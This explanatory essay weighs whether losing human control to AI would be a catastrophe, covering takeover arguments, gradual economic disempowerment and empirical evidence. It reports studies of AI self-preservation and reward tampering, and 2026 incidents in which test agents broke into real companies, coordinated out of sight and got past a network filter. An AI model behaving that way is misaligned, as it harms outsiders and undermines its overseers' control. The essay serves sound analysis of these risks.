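# Whether losing human control to AI is a catastrophe even if the world becomes more capable

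## What the disagreement is about

Human disempowerment is the loss of power by humans over their own lives or over the course of civilisation. Researchers who study artificial intelligence (AI) discuss it because AI systems may one day do most of the work and make most of the decisions that now need people. The term leaves open whether the loss would be bad. It looks obviously bad if the AI systems kill or starve everyone, but this is much less obvious if the world keeps getting richer and more inventive after humans have stopped running it.

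In a hypothetical world some decades from now, AI systems run the firms, laboratories and governments. Economic output and the rate of discovery are both a hundred times what they are today. The human population is roughly the same size as it is now. People still vote and own shares, but their votes and spending have little effect on what gets built, what gets studied or what the law allows, and they have no realistic way to regain that influence. This description leaves out how the AI systems gained their position, what they are trying to achieve, and whether any of them can feel anything.

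Some people think losing human control to AI would be a catastrophe in itself, even if the world became more capable. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar case, in which the economy thrives by the usual measures and humans keep their wealth but lose their influence. The paper argues that this would be "an enormous loss of human potential" even if nobody's quality of life fell below today's level, because humanity could no longer direct resources towards ends it chose.

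Others call it progress, because there is far more intelligence in the world than before. The strong form of this view is successionism, which holds that it would be acceptable or good for AI to replace humanity as the leading form of intelligence. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, the philosopher Thorstad (2026) mentions, without adopting it, one reason for this view, which is that our replacements might be wiser and more numerous than we are. That reason is meant to apply even if no humans survive, so it should apply at least as well if they do.

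Some people won't judge the loss of control until they know what the AI systems value and do. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, observes that anyone optimistic about the future such systems would try to create should consider human disempowerment much less bad. A commenter on the forum post *The argument for near term human disempowerment through AI* objects that "disempowerment" covers both a world where humans get under 1% of income but live very well and one where AI systems keep them poor and oppressed. The commenter finds the first acceptable and the second much worse.

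People who say "catastrophe" and people who say "progress" disagree about what is valuable, even if they agree on every fact about the example. Those who say "it depends" want more facts, and they can disagree among themselves about what those facts will be. Much confusion comes from mixing up the dispute over values with the dispute over facts, and a few technical terms help keep them apart.

### Alignment, goals and power

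In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) describes the alignment problem as, roughly, the problem of getting artificial agents to have the aims their human makers intend. The problem concerns goals, not skill. In Carlsmith's example, a system tries to make money on the stock market, as its designers intended, but loses money by misjudging a share price. The system has failed, but it isn't misaligned. An AI is unaligned if its goals are not those its makers or humanity intended. Makers and humanity can want different things, so a system that faithfully serves a would-be dictator is aligned with one person. Kulveit and colleagues also apply the word to whole societies, calling an economy aligned to the degree that it gives humans what they want. In that sense, every AI system could obey its owner while the economy drifted away from what humans want.

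"Unaligned" is a much weaker term than it sounds, because it covers even trivial errors in what a system values. As Thorstad points out, a system that cares slightly too much about people drinking green tea is unaligned, but this is no cause for worry. He argues that misalignment would end in human disempowerment only if the error were far larger. The system would have to give much too little weight to the badness of disempowering humans, or value some other goal so highly that reaching it outweighs that badness. So knowing that unaligned AI runs the world would not be enough to judge how good or bad that world is.

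In *The Superintelligent Will*, the philosopher Bostrom (2012) introduced the orthogonality thesis, which holds that an agent's intelligence puts almost no limit, in principle, on what its final goal could be. A final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake, and by intelligence he means skill at prediction, planning and fitting means to ends. His examples of possible goals include counting the grains of sand on the island of Boracay and maximising the number of paperclips. He allows exceptions in unusual cases, such as an intelligent mind that urgently wants to be stupid and so may not stay intelligent.

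The thesis could be true even if there are objective moral facts. Bostrom borrows the philosopher Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about his future pain except when it will fall on a Tuesday. Parfit thinks this man is irrational. Bostrom replies that the man might still plan superbly, and that "intelligence" here means only skill at planning. Similarly, there could be moral facts that move every fully rational agent, and a brilliant planner might lack the faculty needed to grasp them. If so, problem-solving ability could grow a hundredfold and still serve an end that nobody has reason to care about.

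The thesis is only about what is possible, and Carlsmith, crediting the philosopher David Chalmers, notes that intelligence and good goals might still tend to go together in practice. He doubts that this would happen because the goals are objectively right, since a program built to lose at chess does not start trying to win as it gets smarter. Thorstad is more hopeful about present methods of building AI. He asked GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI, to imagine being a superintelligence whose only aim was to cure cancer quickly, and then asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research. It refused and gave the right moral reasons. That is decent evidence that a language model need not take a badly worded instruction literally. It is weaker evidence about motives, because a system can know what people consider wrong without being motivated to avoid it, and a conversation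 doesn't test what a system would do with real power.

Instrumental convergence, the companion idea, concerns what agents want as a means. Bostrom argues that some things are useful for almost any final goal, so many different intelligent agents would probably pursue them. One is staying in existence, since an agent that no longer exists can't count sand. Others are keeping one's goals unchanged, getting smarter, improving technology and acquiring resources. Most of these are forms of power. Carlsmith cites a small-scale example from OpenAI, which trained two teams of AI agents to play hide-and-seek in a simulated space with movable blocks and ramps. The training rewarded hiders only for staying out of sight and seekers only for seeing them, yet both sides learned to take control of the blocks and ramps.

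Researchers disagree about how strong this tendency is. Tarsney imagines an agent whose goals are drawn at random, in a way that favours no outcome in advance, and calls a means convergent if such an agent would more likely than not pursue it. He finds that power qualifies, but that many choices can't be ranked by how much power they give without knowing the agent's goals. The prediction is firmer for agents with a good chance at near-absolute power. Thorstad objects that agents don't always pursue what would be useful to them. Money would help him with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. Carlsmith had already answered a milder version of this objection by pointing out that few people devote their lives to building a billion-dollar company, but most would cross the street to pick up a billion-dollar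 cheque. The two points are largely compatible, because crossing the street wrongs nobody, while Thorstad doubts that AI systems would accept the ruin of humanity in order to gain power.

Power is as useful for curing diseases as for making paperclips, so an observer who learns that an AI system has gathered power learns little about what it will do with it. This consequence of convergence matters more for judging the outcome than the dispute does. How the system gained power is better evidence of what it will do, because good goals can rule out some ways of getting power, as Carlsmith notes.

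In ethics, a moral patient is a being whose interests count morally for its own sake, such as a dog but presumably not a thermostat. If the AI systems in the opening example are moral patients, their lives count in judging the outcome, and so do any wrongs that humans do them in trying to keep control. Carlsmith thinks that sophisticated systems might qualify, and might even have just claims to political rights, but that we currently have very little idea how to tell.

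Expected value is the average value of the possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability: $EV = p_1v_1 + p_2v_2 + \dots$. In an invented example, an empty universe is worth 0 and the best future within reach is worth 100. If AI systems in charge have a 30% chance of building something worth 60 and otherwise build something worthless, the expected value is 18. If a future under human control is equally likely to be worth 70 or 10, its expected value is 40, so losing control is a heavy loss. If the 30% were 80% instead, the AI-run future would have the higher expected value, at 48, without any change in anyone's view of what is valuable. Someone who answers "it depends" can therefore reach a verdict before the facts are known, but needs an estimate for the human future as well as the AI one.

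### The premise with the least defence

Arguments that AI threatens humanity's future usually begin with several steps about technology, incentives and the behaviour of AI systems, and end with the premise that human disempowerment would be an existential catastrophe. An existential catastrophe is roughly an event that destroys a large fraction of the value or potential of the long-term future. Without that last premise, the arguments support the conclusion that something very large will happen, but not that it would be a catastrophe.

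The premise that human disempowerment would be a catastrophe gets surprisingly little attention. Carlsmith's six-premise version of the argument for AI risk is among the most careful, but he concentrates on the second to fifth premises. He gives the sixth, that disempowerment would be a catastrophe, a probability of 95% (conditional on the others) and adds, "I haven't thought about this one very much". His overall estimate is the product of the six probabilities, so halving the sixth would halve the total risk. Thorstad, a critic of the argument, mentions some ways to deny the premise in a single sentence, then attacks instrumental convergence instead. Bales (2024), in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, mostly sets aside whether disempowerment is undesirable, remarking that a cruel dictator's loss of control is a different matter from the loss of democratic control.

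This is understandable, because the premise has a lot of support in the scenarios these writers mostly have in mind. Tarsney separates three grounds for it. Disempowerment might be catastrophic in itself, the AI's final goals might be terrible for humans (as when it turns the solar system into paperclips), or the AI might do terrible things on its way to power, such as killing or enslaving people who could threaten it. All three apply in a violent takeover by a paperclip maximiser, so it hardly matters there which one justifies the premise.

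In the opening example, the humans are alive and the systems' goals are unknown, so neither extermination nor those goals can be the reason for calling the outcome a catastrophe. Unless we learn more about the goals or the history, the only remaining reason is that losing control is catastrophic in itself. Kulveit and colleagues defend a version of that claim, but briefly. Much of their paper's force comes from a worse case, in which humans can no longer afford food or land.

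Many practical choices depend on this disagreement. If loss of control is itself the catastrophe, then a society that gradually hands over its decisions because machines are cheaper and better is heading for catastrophe even if nobody gets hurt, and making each AI system obedient won't be enough to prevent it. If what matters is the systems' values, then the most important work is on those values, and a slow handover to systems with good ones might be fine. If more intelligence is good whoever has it, then efforts to keep control do more harm than good.

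### The questions in order

Nobody can judge the opening example without filling in what it leaves out. Doing this in a fixed order helps, because later answers depend on earlier ones.

*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) criticises writers on the subject for often not saying what control is. It defines control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them, which is different from the ability to give orders to an AI. Control in this sense comes in levels. The humans in the example may be able to choose their dinner, friends and town, and get what they choose, but no group of humans can decide to halt a construction programme and have it halt. This loss is real, but more specific than "losing control" suggests.

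Humans might lose control because AI systems seize power, which is called AI takeover, or they might lose influence step by step as AI replaces them in the economy, culture and the state, which is called gradual disempowerment. The resulting worlds could look identical, but how humans lost control would still bear on whether anyone was wronged and give evidence about what the AI systems are like.

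The hundredfold growth also needs to be spelled out, including what grows and who benefits. Kulveit and colleagues imagine an economy that ends up devoted almost entirely to building computing infrastructure and running calculations that no human understands, towards goals irrelevant to humans. Its output might be enormous. But the new capability can't be weighed against the loss of human control until someone has said which ends it serves.

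One must then choose a definition of catastrophe, since existing definitions differ on what a future must fall short of to count as one. Permanence matters under all of them. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) grants that humans might stay numerous and prosperous while permanently losing influence, but holds that evidence of more automation does not show this. Humans must have lost any realistic means of restoring their influence, and the loss must be large enough to curtail humanity's future potential. The opening example stipulates that the loss is permanent, which would be among the hardest things to establish in a real case.

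The value of the outcome depends on whether the AI systems are moral patients, how the humans fare, and which moral view one holds. Most of these judgments will be probabilistic.

The last question is whether control matters in itself, which can be isolated only once the other questions have answers. The philosopher Sven Nyholm, whose work Chin and colleagues discuss, points out that self-control is usually good, while control over others, as in slavery, is not. Carlsmith does not claim that humans have a deep right to power over AI systems. He thinks that sharing power with them may turn out to be right, provided that humans choose it knowingly. One test is to imagine that the world described in the opening has turned out splendidly, with happy humans and AI systems that are conscious, kind and flourishing. Anyone who still thinks that something important went wrong when humans stopped making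 the decisions believes that control has value in itself, and must also judge how much value it has.

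## What humans would lose in an AI takeover

Most arguments that AI threatens humanity's future are about AI takeover, not a gradual loss of influence. The table lists the six premises of Carlsmith's April 2021 version of the takeover argument, with the probability he gave each, assuming the earlier ones are true. The labels are Thorstad's, and the running product is the probability that all the premises up to that point are true.

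| Premise | Claim, for the period up to 2070 | Probability | Running product |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Possibility | It becomes possible and affordable to build AI systems that make plans, understand what power would get them, and beat the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as research, strategy or persuasion | 65% | 65% |
| Incentives | There are strong incentives to build such systems | 80% | 52% |
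| Alignment difficulty | Systems that would not seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that would, but that still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% |
| Power-seeking | Some deployed systems seek power in unintended ways, together causing more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| Disempowerment | This grows until it permanently disempowers almost all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% |
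| Catastrophe | That disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith expected planning and strategic understanding to be useful for many jobs, but allowed that collections of narrow tools might do those jobs instead. He found it harder to judge how difficult alignment would be. He thought removing every tendency to seek power would be very hard, but a developer only needs a system that behaves well in the situations it will actually meet, and penalising visible power-seeking in training might do much to achieve this. He expected the less responsible developers to deploy risky systems anyway and others to feel pressure to follow, though he expected smaller accidents to give some warning first. He thought humans might well contain a problem that did a trillion dollars of damage, about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, before it left them powerless.

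These numbers are now dated, and Carlsmith never held them firmly. When he tried low and high values for the premises, the total ranged from about 1% to about 40%. His own central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood. In a note added in May 2022, he raised the total to above 10% but gave no new figures for the separate premises. The figure for incentives is probably the most outdated, since AI companies now compete to sell agents that plan and act with little supervision.

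The last premise, the one at issue here, lowers Carlsmith's total only slightly, from 5.4% to 5.1%. Superforecasters (generalists with strong records in prediction) later assessed the same argument and gave this premise only 40%. Using their figure would lower his total to about 2.2% and would mean that most worlds in which AI disempowers humanity do not count as existential catastrophes. The superforecasters disagreed with him even more about whether the disempowerment would happen, giving that premise 5% where he gave it 40%.

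Besides the hope that our replacements might be wiser and more numerous, Thorstad mentions two grounds for denying the last premise. One is that creating people with good lives does not make the world better, and the other is that our descendants might suffer. He offers both as reasons why a future without humanity might not be catastrophic, and they bear much less directly on a world where new generations of humans are still born but no longer decide anything.

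### Three kinds of disempowerment

The disempowerment premise doesn't require a single AI ruler. Carlsmith compares humanity's position with that of chimpanzees, which humans have disempowered even though no one person or institution runs the world. This disempowerment takes several forms, since humans can capture chimpanzees, clear the forest they feed in, and make all the large decisions about the planet without them. A chimpanzee in a well-protected reserve is affected mainly by the last of these, and may be doing fine. Bales distinguishes the equivalent losses for humans, starting with two meanings of "power".

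An agent has "power over" another if it can get the other to do things they wouldn't otherwise do, and "power to" if it is capable of a broad range of actions. An agent can have power over people without disempowering them. Bales borrows the example of an honourable basketball coach who sets the training and picks the positions, with the players' consent and to further their skills and careers. It would be odd to say that this coach disempowers the team.

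Domination, in Bales's sense, is illegitimate power over someone. He mostly leaves open what makes power illegitimate, but one plausible factor is whether its holder could use it against the interests of the people under it. AI systems that ran the police and forced people to work in chip factories would clearly dominate them. Suppose instead that AI systems control the armed forces and the banks and could compel anyone to do anything, but never do. People live well and human governments still set the course of civilisation. On the republican view, associated with the philosopher Philip Pettit, this unused power is enough for domination, even though people lose nothing else. Bales takes no position on this and concentrates on power that AI systems exercise.

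Incapacitation is the loss of the ability to build a good daily life, which includes getting food and shelter, forming relationships and finding some meaning in what one does. It would occur if AI systems took so much land and energy that people could no longer feed themselves. It could also occur on its own, without other losses of control. If AI-run factories drained the water from one region, the people there could no longer farm, but no AI system would be giving them orders, and humans elsewhere would still make the decisions that shape the world.

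Humanity as a whole is disenfranchised when humans lose influence over the decisions that shape civilisation. Bales's standard for human influence is low enough that a single human dictator ruling by whim would meet it. His example is a future in which humans keep most of Earth's resources and flourish there, while AI systems take the rest of the Milky Way and build a civilisation across it. The humans might even have weapons destructive enough to deter the AI systems from interfering with them, in which case nobody dominates them. But they have no say in almost everything that civilisation does.

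Bales notes that some people would refuse to call this disempowerment, since humanity can still create a flourishing civilisation of its own. He suspects that whether people use the word depends partly on whether they think the outcome is bad. That is a good reason to identify which of the three losses has occurred before arguing about whether to call it disempowerment. The people in the opening example are disenfranchised by assumption. They may or may not be incapacitated, and whether AI systems dominate them depends on what those systems could make them do.

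### When AI power would cause each loss

Bales shows that powerful AI does not by itself imply powerless humans. The argument that it does, because one party's gain in power is always another's loss, confuses two meanings of "power". Illegitimate power over someone always disempowers that person. But the argument that AI systems will seek power is about power to do things, which one party can gain without anyone else losing it. For example, a researcher who cures cancer may become rich, and the patients she saves can also do more than before. Anyone who predicts human disempowerment therefore has to explain how AI systems' abilities would reduce those of humans.

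In looking for such routes, Bales assumes that AI systems gain substantial power and that their goals include no respect for human flourishing. Even then, the systems would need a reason to control people. Human labour might be useful to them, or free humans might threaten them by shutting them down or building a rival. Both reasons apply only within a certain range of ability, which Bales calls the Goldilocks zone. A weak system can't control humans, while an extremely capable one may do every job better itself and face no threat from them. Bales allows that the zone may not exist, since any system able to overpower humanity might already be too capable to need human labour or be threatened by humans. AI systems might also pass through the zone, dominating humans for a while and then leaving them alone. That would be terrible for the people who lived through it, but it would not satisfy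 Carlsmith's premise, which requires permanent disempowerment.

Active domination also becomes much more likely if force works better than trade. Countries often trade for the benefits of each other's labour because war harms even the winner. An AI system that attacked humans would face retaliation from people using their own AI systems, perhaps in alliance with its competitors, so it might do better to pay for what it wants. Bales thinks an AI system could still dominate people peacefully, through economic pressure or manipulation. But the argument that AI would dominate humans then also needs an explanation of why an exchange that humans accept would leave them under illegitimate power.

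Incapacitation depends heavily on how ambitious the AI systems' goals are. Bales contrasts a stock-trading system that aims to advise on one trade within the next minute with one that aims to make as much money as possible, without limit and forever. The first needs few resources and has little reason to influence how people live. The second has a reason to extract as much work from people as it can, suppress even minor interference, and take whatever resources it can get.

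Taking resources can incapacitate people without anyone controlling them, so this route needs no Goldilocks zone. Humans might be useless and harmless to an AI system and still be in its way. In AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky's extreme version, the system neither loves nor hates us but has other uses for our atoms. Bales points out that this requires a goal so unlimited that even the matter in human bodies is worth taking, and the ability to take nearly everything. Many AI systems with more modest goals could have a similar effect if each took a small amount and together they left people without enough, much as locusts can strip a field although each one eats little.

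Disenfranchisement also becomes more likely when an AI system's goals cover long periods and large scales, since the system would have reason to use civilisation's resources to pursue them. It might control humans directly, or leave them too little to build a civilisation worth having. It might also leave them plenty and take the far larger remainder, as in the galactic example. A system that cares somewhat about humans might do this, so humans living well under AI would not show that they had kept any influence. Systems with limited goals would usually have no reason to take over civilisation, but Bales gives an exception in which taking over is so easy that a coalition of them agrees to do it and share the gains.

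Bales concludes that the most radical kinds of disempowerment would require AI systems to be extremely powerful. An AI system needs only a modest advantage to underpay a worker or outbid a town for electricity. But to deprive all of humanity of a decent life or of any say in its future, AI systems would have to overcome organised human resistance, including the AI systems on the human side, and keep taking more long after most goals would be satisfied. He thinks the case for human disempowerment is relatively strong if AI systems become far more capable than humans and pursue power without limit. He leaves the question open because he considers the existing arguments for those assumptions speculative.

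This conclusion covers only power that AI systems seize. Humans could also lose influence through gradual disempowerment, in which no AI system has to defeat anyone. But extreme AI capability does not guarantee that humans lose influence. Bales suggests that if some AI systems care about human flourishing, they might build institutions that stop other AI systems from gaining illegitimate power over people. The systems' goals therefore affect how much humans lose, as well as what the rest of the world gains.

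### The evidence from AI agents so far

Experiments can't yet show whether AI systems will become that powerful, but they can test for some of the abilities and habits a takeover would involve. In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) reviewed 19 studies of eight such properties. Three of the researchers independently judged whether each study measured the right thing, covered the whole property, and had results that would carry over to real use. Overall, they call loss of control "weakly plausible", a label that describes the direction and quality of the evidence and isn't an estimate of probability.

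Six of the eight properties received the same label: agency, persuasion, strategic deception, self-preservation, reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how the system is scored) and goal misgeneralisation (learning a goal that fits the training but goes wrong elsewhere). The evidence leaned against situational awareness (a system's knowledge of itself and its circumstances). The two available studies of autonomous replication (a system copying itself and keeping the copies running without help) gave conflicting results.

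The experiments behind these labels are often striking but artificial. In one that the review describes, Denison and colleagues trained language models on a series of tasks that were increasingly easy to cheat at. Some of the models then rewrote their own reward, which nobody had trained them to do, and further training did not eliminate the behaviour. This happened less than 1% of the time, and only after training designed to encourage cheating. Lynch and colleagues put 16 models in staged crises where they faced being shut down, and saw self-preserving behaviour. But a harmful act was the only option that preserved the model's goal, so the models may just have been solving the problem they were given.

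None of the 19 studies scored well on whether its results would carry over to real use. Uuk and colleagues think this may be partly unavoidable, because a fully realistic test of the most dangerous abilities would itself be dangerous. They also expect their selection to favour striking positive results, since researchers pay less attention to null results. The evidence is therefore too weak for much confidence either way. It also covers systems only up to mid-2025, which makes it old for this field.

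In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skills broke into the real systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. An independent investigation published in August by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, found that supposedly isolated agents had exchanged messages on an unsanctioned board and that hundreds of them had joined the attack. They seemed to be trying mainly to find out how the test's scorer worked. OpenAI's technical report that month also traced the attack to its agents. In July, Anthropic, another AI developer, had disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured tests (Anadolu Agency, 2026).

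The breach provides some of the evidence missing from the reviewed experiments, because the target was real and nobody had staged the break-in. It shows that AI agents can act together, exceed their authority and harm outsiders to do well at an assigned task. The review's negative finding on situational awareness may also be out of date, because agents trying to understand a scorer presumably know they are being scored. That inference is weak, though, since they may have learned this from the task itself.

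In June, a month before the breach, Thorstad wrote that no existing example of goal misgeneralisation came close to the degree the takeover argument requires. One of his examples is an agent that learned to open chests with keys and then, where keys were plentiful, collected keys and ignored the chests. The breach is much more serious than that, but it doesn't meet his standard either. The agents' known aim, which was narrow in Bales's terms, was to learn about a test. Breaking into a company for that purpose showed a disregard for other people's property, but it didn't show that they would accept the permanent disempowerment of humanity or that they wanted anything beyond the end of the test.

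Uuk and colleagues define loss of control as a developer's failure to reliably predict or steer a system. The breach fits that definition, but it isn't disempowerment in any of Bales's three senses, because OpenAI's agents gained no lasting power over anyone, didn't take away anyone's capacity for a decent life, and left the decisions about AI with humans. A developer can lose control of a system for a few days without humanity losing control of its future, and reports can use "loss of control" for either.

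Carlsmith anticipated incidents of this kind, which he called warning shots. His examples included AI agents escaping contained environments and gaining unauthorised access to resources. He thought warning shots might not be enough because a developer may correct the visible behaviour without correcting the goal behind it, more capable systems may get better at avoiding detection, and competitors may press on regardless. OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks after the breach. In September, another of its agents got past a network filter during training and queried an outside chatbot, and OpenAI stopped that training run (Press Trust of India, 2026). People could still intervene in both cases, which would be impossible if humanity were disenfranchised. But in July OpenAI took about a week after the attack ended to discover that its agents were probably responsible, and by then Hugging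 Face had made the attack public.

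## How human influence can shrink while the world grows more capable

Kulveit and colleagues describe a gradual disempowerment in which people hand over work and decisions a few at a time because machines handle them better or more cheaply. Firms and governments then become more productive but have less and less reason to serve people.

### Why institutions serve people at all

People make institutions serve them partly on purpose, by voting, striking, boycotting firms and choosing what to buy. Kulveit and colleagues call this explicit alignment. They put more weight on implicit alignment, which arises because institutions can't function without human labour and cooperation. A government that wants tax revenue needs people who are healthy and educated enough to earn, and even a dictator needs police officers who will obey. Every economy and state so far has had this dependence, so its effect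 is easy to overlook.

In the United States, pay for labour has made up about 60% of national income for over a century, and consumer spending is about 70% of it. Most people pay for what they consume by working, so firms need them both as workers and as customers. If AI systems did the work, wages would shrink towards zero. Unless people had some other income, their spending would shrink too, and with it their influence over what firms make. Strikes would put little pressure on employers, and an industry that people refused to work in on moral grounds could use AI instead.

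States depend on people for taxes, soldiers and officials. Soldiers may refuse to fire on a crowd, especially if the government mistreats their families. Automated police and armies would remove that check, and better surveillance might let a government stop a protest before it began. The nearest existing parallel is the rentier state, which lives on income such as oil revenue instead of its citizens' taxes and can use the money to buy the loyalty of the elite and the army. Saudi Arabia and Oman are high-income rentier states where many people live well with little say in government, much like the people in the opening example. *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) is wrong to include them with Venezuela when it claims that most citizens of the three countries live in abject poverty because their governments have no incentive to look after them.

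The argument about culture is less familiar. Ideas and customs have always needed people to carry them, so a belief that ruined its believers tended to die out with their communities. This put a loose limit on how harmful a culture could become. If AI systems write, recommend and eventually read most of what circulates, an idea could spread even if it did people nothing but harm. Kulveit and colleagues give the mostly harmless early example of Sydney, a moody and sometimes hostile persona that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. Users' posts and news stories about Sydney entered the training data of later models, and models from other companies now behave similarly after a few lines of prompting.

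Kulveit and colleagues argue that relying on one institution to correct another only shifts the burden between them. For example, if the state taxed AI firms and paid everyone an income, citizens would keep their income but lose their bargaining power, because they would depend on a government that no longer needed their taxes. Firms could also spend their profits on lobbying and on changing public attitudes, as the tobacco industry did for decades.

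In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a detailed criticism of the argument, Tom Davidson asks why the economy, culture and the state wouldn't keep each other working well, given that they start that way. Their influence on each other could either keep them working well or make them worse, so the argument also needs Kulveit and colleagues' claim that the incentive to replace people acts on firms, governments and audiences at the same time.

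### Why each step looks like an improvement

Whoever hands control to AI usually gains from it. The careers organisation 80,000 Hours gives the example of a financial firm whose AI trading systems beat human traders. The firm sees this as a success, and its competitors copy it. Later, a company's board might try to overrule its AI systems and see the share price fall because the AI strategy was better. A government that automates its administration might get lower crime, less petty corruption and better public services. The board and the government would both have good evidence that handing over control was right.

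Refusing to hand work over to AI is difficult. A firm that insists on close human oversight may lose to one that doesn't, and countries face the same problem with their rivals. Employing people also means following minimum wage laws and safety rules and paying payroll taxes, few of which have an equivalent for AI. And once people expect machines to take over a skill, they have less reason to learn it, which makes the machines harder to do without.

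Even wages could be a misleading guide to human influence. Kulveit and colleagues sketch a simplified model, inspired by simulations by the economists Korinek and Suh, in which wages rise while AI takes over the first tasks, then collapse before it has taken over all of them. The early rise makes sense if the tasks left to people become bottlenecks. A government that relied on falling wages as a warning would see some of the highest wages shortly before the collapse.

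### Richer people with less influence

Suppose that output grows a hundredfold while the share going to people falls from 60%, roughly what American workers get now, to 1%.

| | Before | After | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Total output | 100 | 10,000 | 100 times as much |
| Human share | 60% | 1% | one-sixtieth |
| Output that people can direct | 60 | 100 | about 1.7 times as much |
| Output that others direct | 40 | 9,900 | about 250 times as much |

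People end up with about 1.7 times the resources they had. Over 30 years that would be growth of 1.7% a year, which would feel like an ordinary economy. But the share of the economy's output that they direct falls from more than half to a hundredth, so a firm deciding whether to build homes or data centres has little reason to think about people.

If output grows by a factor of $G$ and the human share of it changes from $s_0$ to $s_1$, the resources people have change by a factor of $G \times s_1/s_0$. With 100-fold growth and a starting share of 60%, people end up with more resources as long as their final share is above 0.6%. Their living standards are therefore a very poor measure of their influence.

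The example counts only workers' income as the human share, but most of the remaining 40% goes to people who own capital. If the human share includes their income, it starts near 100%, and a fall to 1% leaves humans with about the same resources as before. Whether the owners would also lose their share is one of the main points in dispute.

The 1.7-fold gain also requires that the things people need don't become more expensive relative to everything else. Kulveit and colleagues describe a worse case, "absolute disempowerment", in which AI systems outbid people for land, energy and raw materials, and people struggle to meet basic needs in a booming economy. If humans and AI systems spend the same fraction of their income on energy and land, each side gets a share in proportion to its income. When people's share of income falls from 60% to 1% and the energy supply grows 20-fold, they go from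 60% of 100 units of energy to 1% of 2,000, a third of what they had. The amount of land stays fixed, so they end up with a sixtieth of the land they had.

Even if people spent all their income on land and AI systems spent only a fifth of theirs, people would get only about 5% of the land. They might not have enough to eat, even though cheap machine intelligence could supply them with excellent medicine and endless entertainment.

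This calculation is pessimistic in some ways. AI systems may want much less land than their income could buy, and landowners can keep their land or grow rich by selling it. The shortage would mainly hurt people who own no land. But landowners would be safe only while the law upheld their titles. Korinek and the economist Joseph Stiglitz think competition with AI could leave humans too weak to defend their property rights.

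### Could people get their influence back?

Kulveit and colleagues think the loss of human influence could become "effectively irreversible", which matters because a temporary loss would hardly be an existential catastrophe. They think people would also lose the means of regaining influence. People who don't work can't strike, people who pay no taxes can't withhold them, and protesters facing automated police can't hope that the police will change sides. A country that reversed course alone might fall behind countries that didn't. Kulveit and colleagues therefore expect most limits on AI's influence to be stopgaps.

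Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that this scenario includes feedback that speeds up the loss of human influence but omits feedback that would slow it down. In the scenario, society slides towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition, whereas real people organise, refuse and fight. He expects the path to branch and perhaps reverse.

This is a fair criticism of the scenario as a forecast. It is weaker against the claim that the loss of influence would be irreversible, because much past opposition worked by withholding labour and obedience that AI would make unnecessary. So a lot depends on whether people object while their work is still needed. Judging by the wage model, the obvious harm could come too late for that. But Jedlička also points out that people act on what they expect, as when depositors ruin a healthy bank because they think it will fail.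 Fear of losing influence might produce political conflict long before the loss was complete.

Kulveit and colleagues give good reasons to think that recovering lost human influence would get harder. To show that it would become practically impossible, they would also have to show that people couldn't regain it with AI systems of their own.

### Owners and voters with AI on their side

Davidson's main objection is that people own the machines. If AI systems earn no wages, all income goes to owners of capital, and AI advisers can invest it for them. If AI systems do earn wages, competition among workers that anyone can copy should push their pay down to the cost of running them, which would leave them little to spend. Governments could also tax their income at more than 50% and give the money to people. The 9,900 units in the example would then belong to people, who would still do nearly all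 the spending and so decide what the economy and the media produce.

Kulveit, replying to Davidson's post, doubts that owners would keep their position through such a rapid transformation. The English landed aristocracy began the industrial revolution in a strong position and still lost power to entrepreneurs, an example that he and his colleagues take from the AI researcher Beren Millidge. Property and taxes also depend on a state that enforces them. And people can own something in name without having any say over it. Britain's tax authority still collects revenue in the king's name, but the king doesn't decide how much it collects or what the government does with it.

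Another commenter points out that English kings didn't lose their powers slowly and subtly. Parliament's supporters executed Charles I, and James II lost his throne, which looks more like a takeover. This history is therefore a poor model of gradual disempowerment, although it shows that formal authority can outlast real power.

In a further exchange, Davidson asks why people would depend on the state more than they do now. A commenter answering on Kulveit's behalf says that someone who loses their savings today can still work, whereas someone who lives entirely on investments or state payments might starve if they lost them. As a partial remedy, Davidson suggests that the state give everyone money from taxes on AI and require them by law to invest it and spend only the returns. Their income then wouldn't depend on a new government decision every year. *Position* recommends taxing AI soon,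 before governments lose their incentive to care for their citizens. Both proposals rely on future governments to keep these policies in place once they no longer need their citizens.

Davidson suggests that every voter could have an AI system that represents their political interests. Kulveit thinks the systems inside government would matter more, and asks whom they would serve. If they served the state as an institution, politicians might approve decisions they had no real part in. If they served one person, such as a president, the country would be close to a dictatorship. Davidson replies that officials should be able to see this coming and change the systems' goals, but neither side has much evidence.

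Even if Davidson is right about ownership, his argument mainly applies to people who own a lot. He accepts that it points to a heavy concentration of economic power among humans. If a few thousand people directed the 9,900 units, humanity as a whole would still have influence by Bales's low standard, but almost everyone else would be in the same position as the people in the opening example.

### The record of past automation

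Machines have been displacing workers since the industrial revolution, and people have become much richer. Kulveit and colleagues, following Korinek and Stiglitz, argue that AI may be different because earlier machines took over narrow tasks and left the rest to people. A calculator does the arithmetic, but somebody has to know which sums are worth doing. AI might do both. Past cases can't confirm or refute this argument, because the economy still needed people in all of them.

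Pensioners are a better test. They do little paid work yet often live well in rich countries, so a society can look after people whose labour it doesn't need. But pensioners vote, and the workers who support them expect to grow old themselves. AI systems would have no such reason to support humans, so the example of pensioners is reassuring only if people with influence, or the AI systems themselves, care about people without influence.

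### Is this just misalignment?

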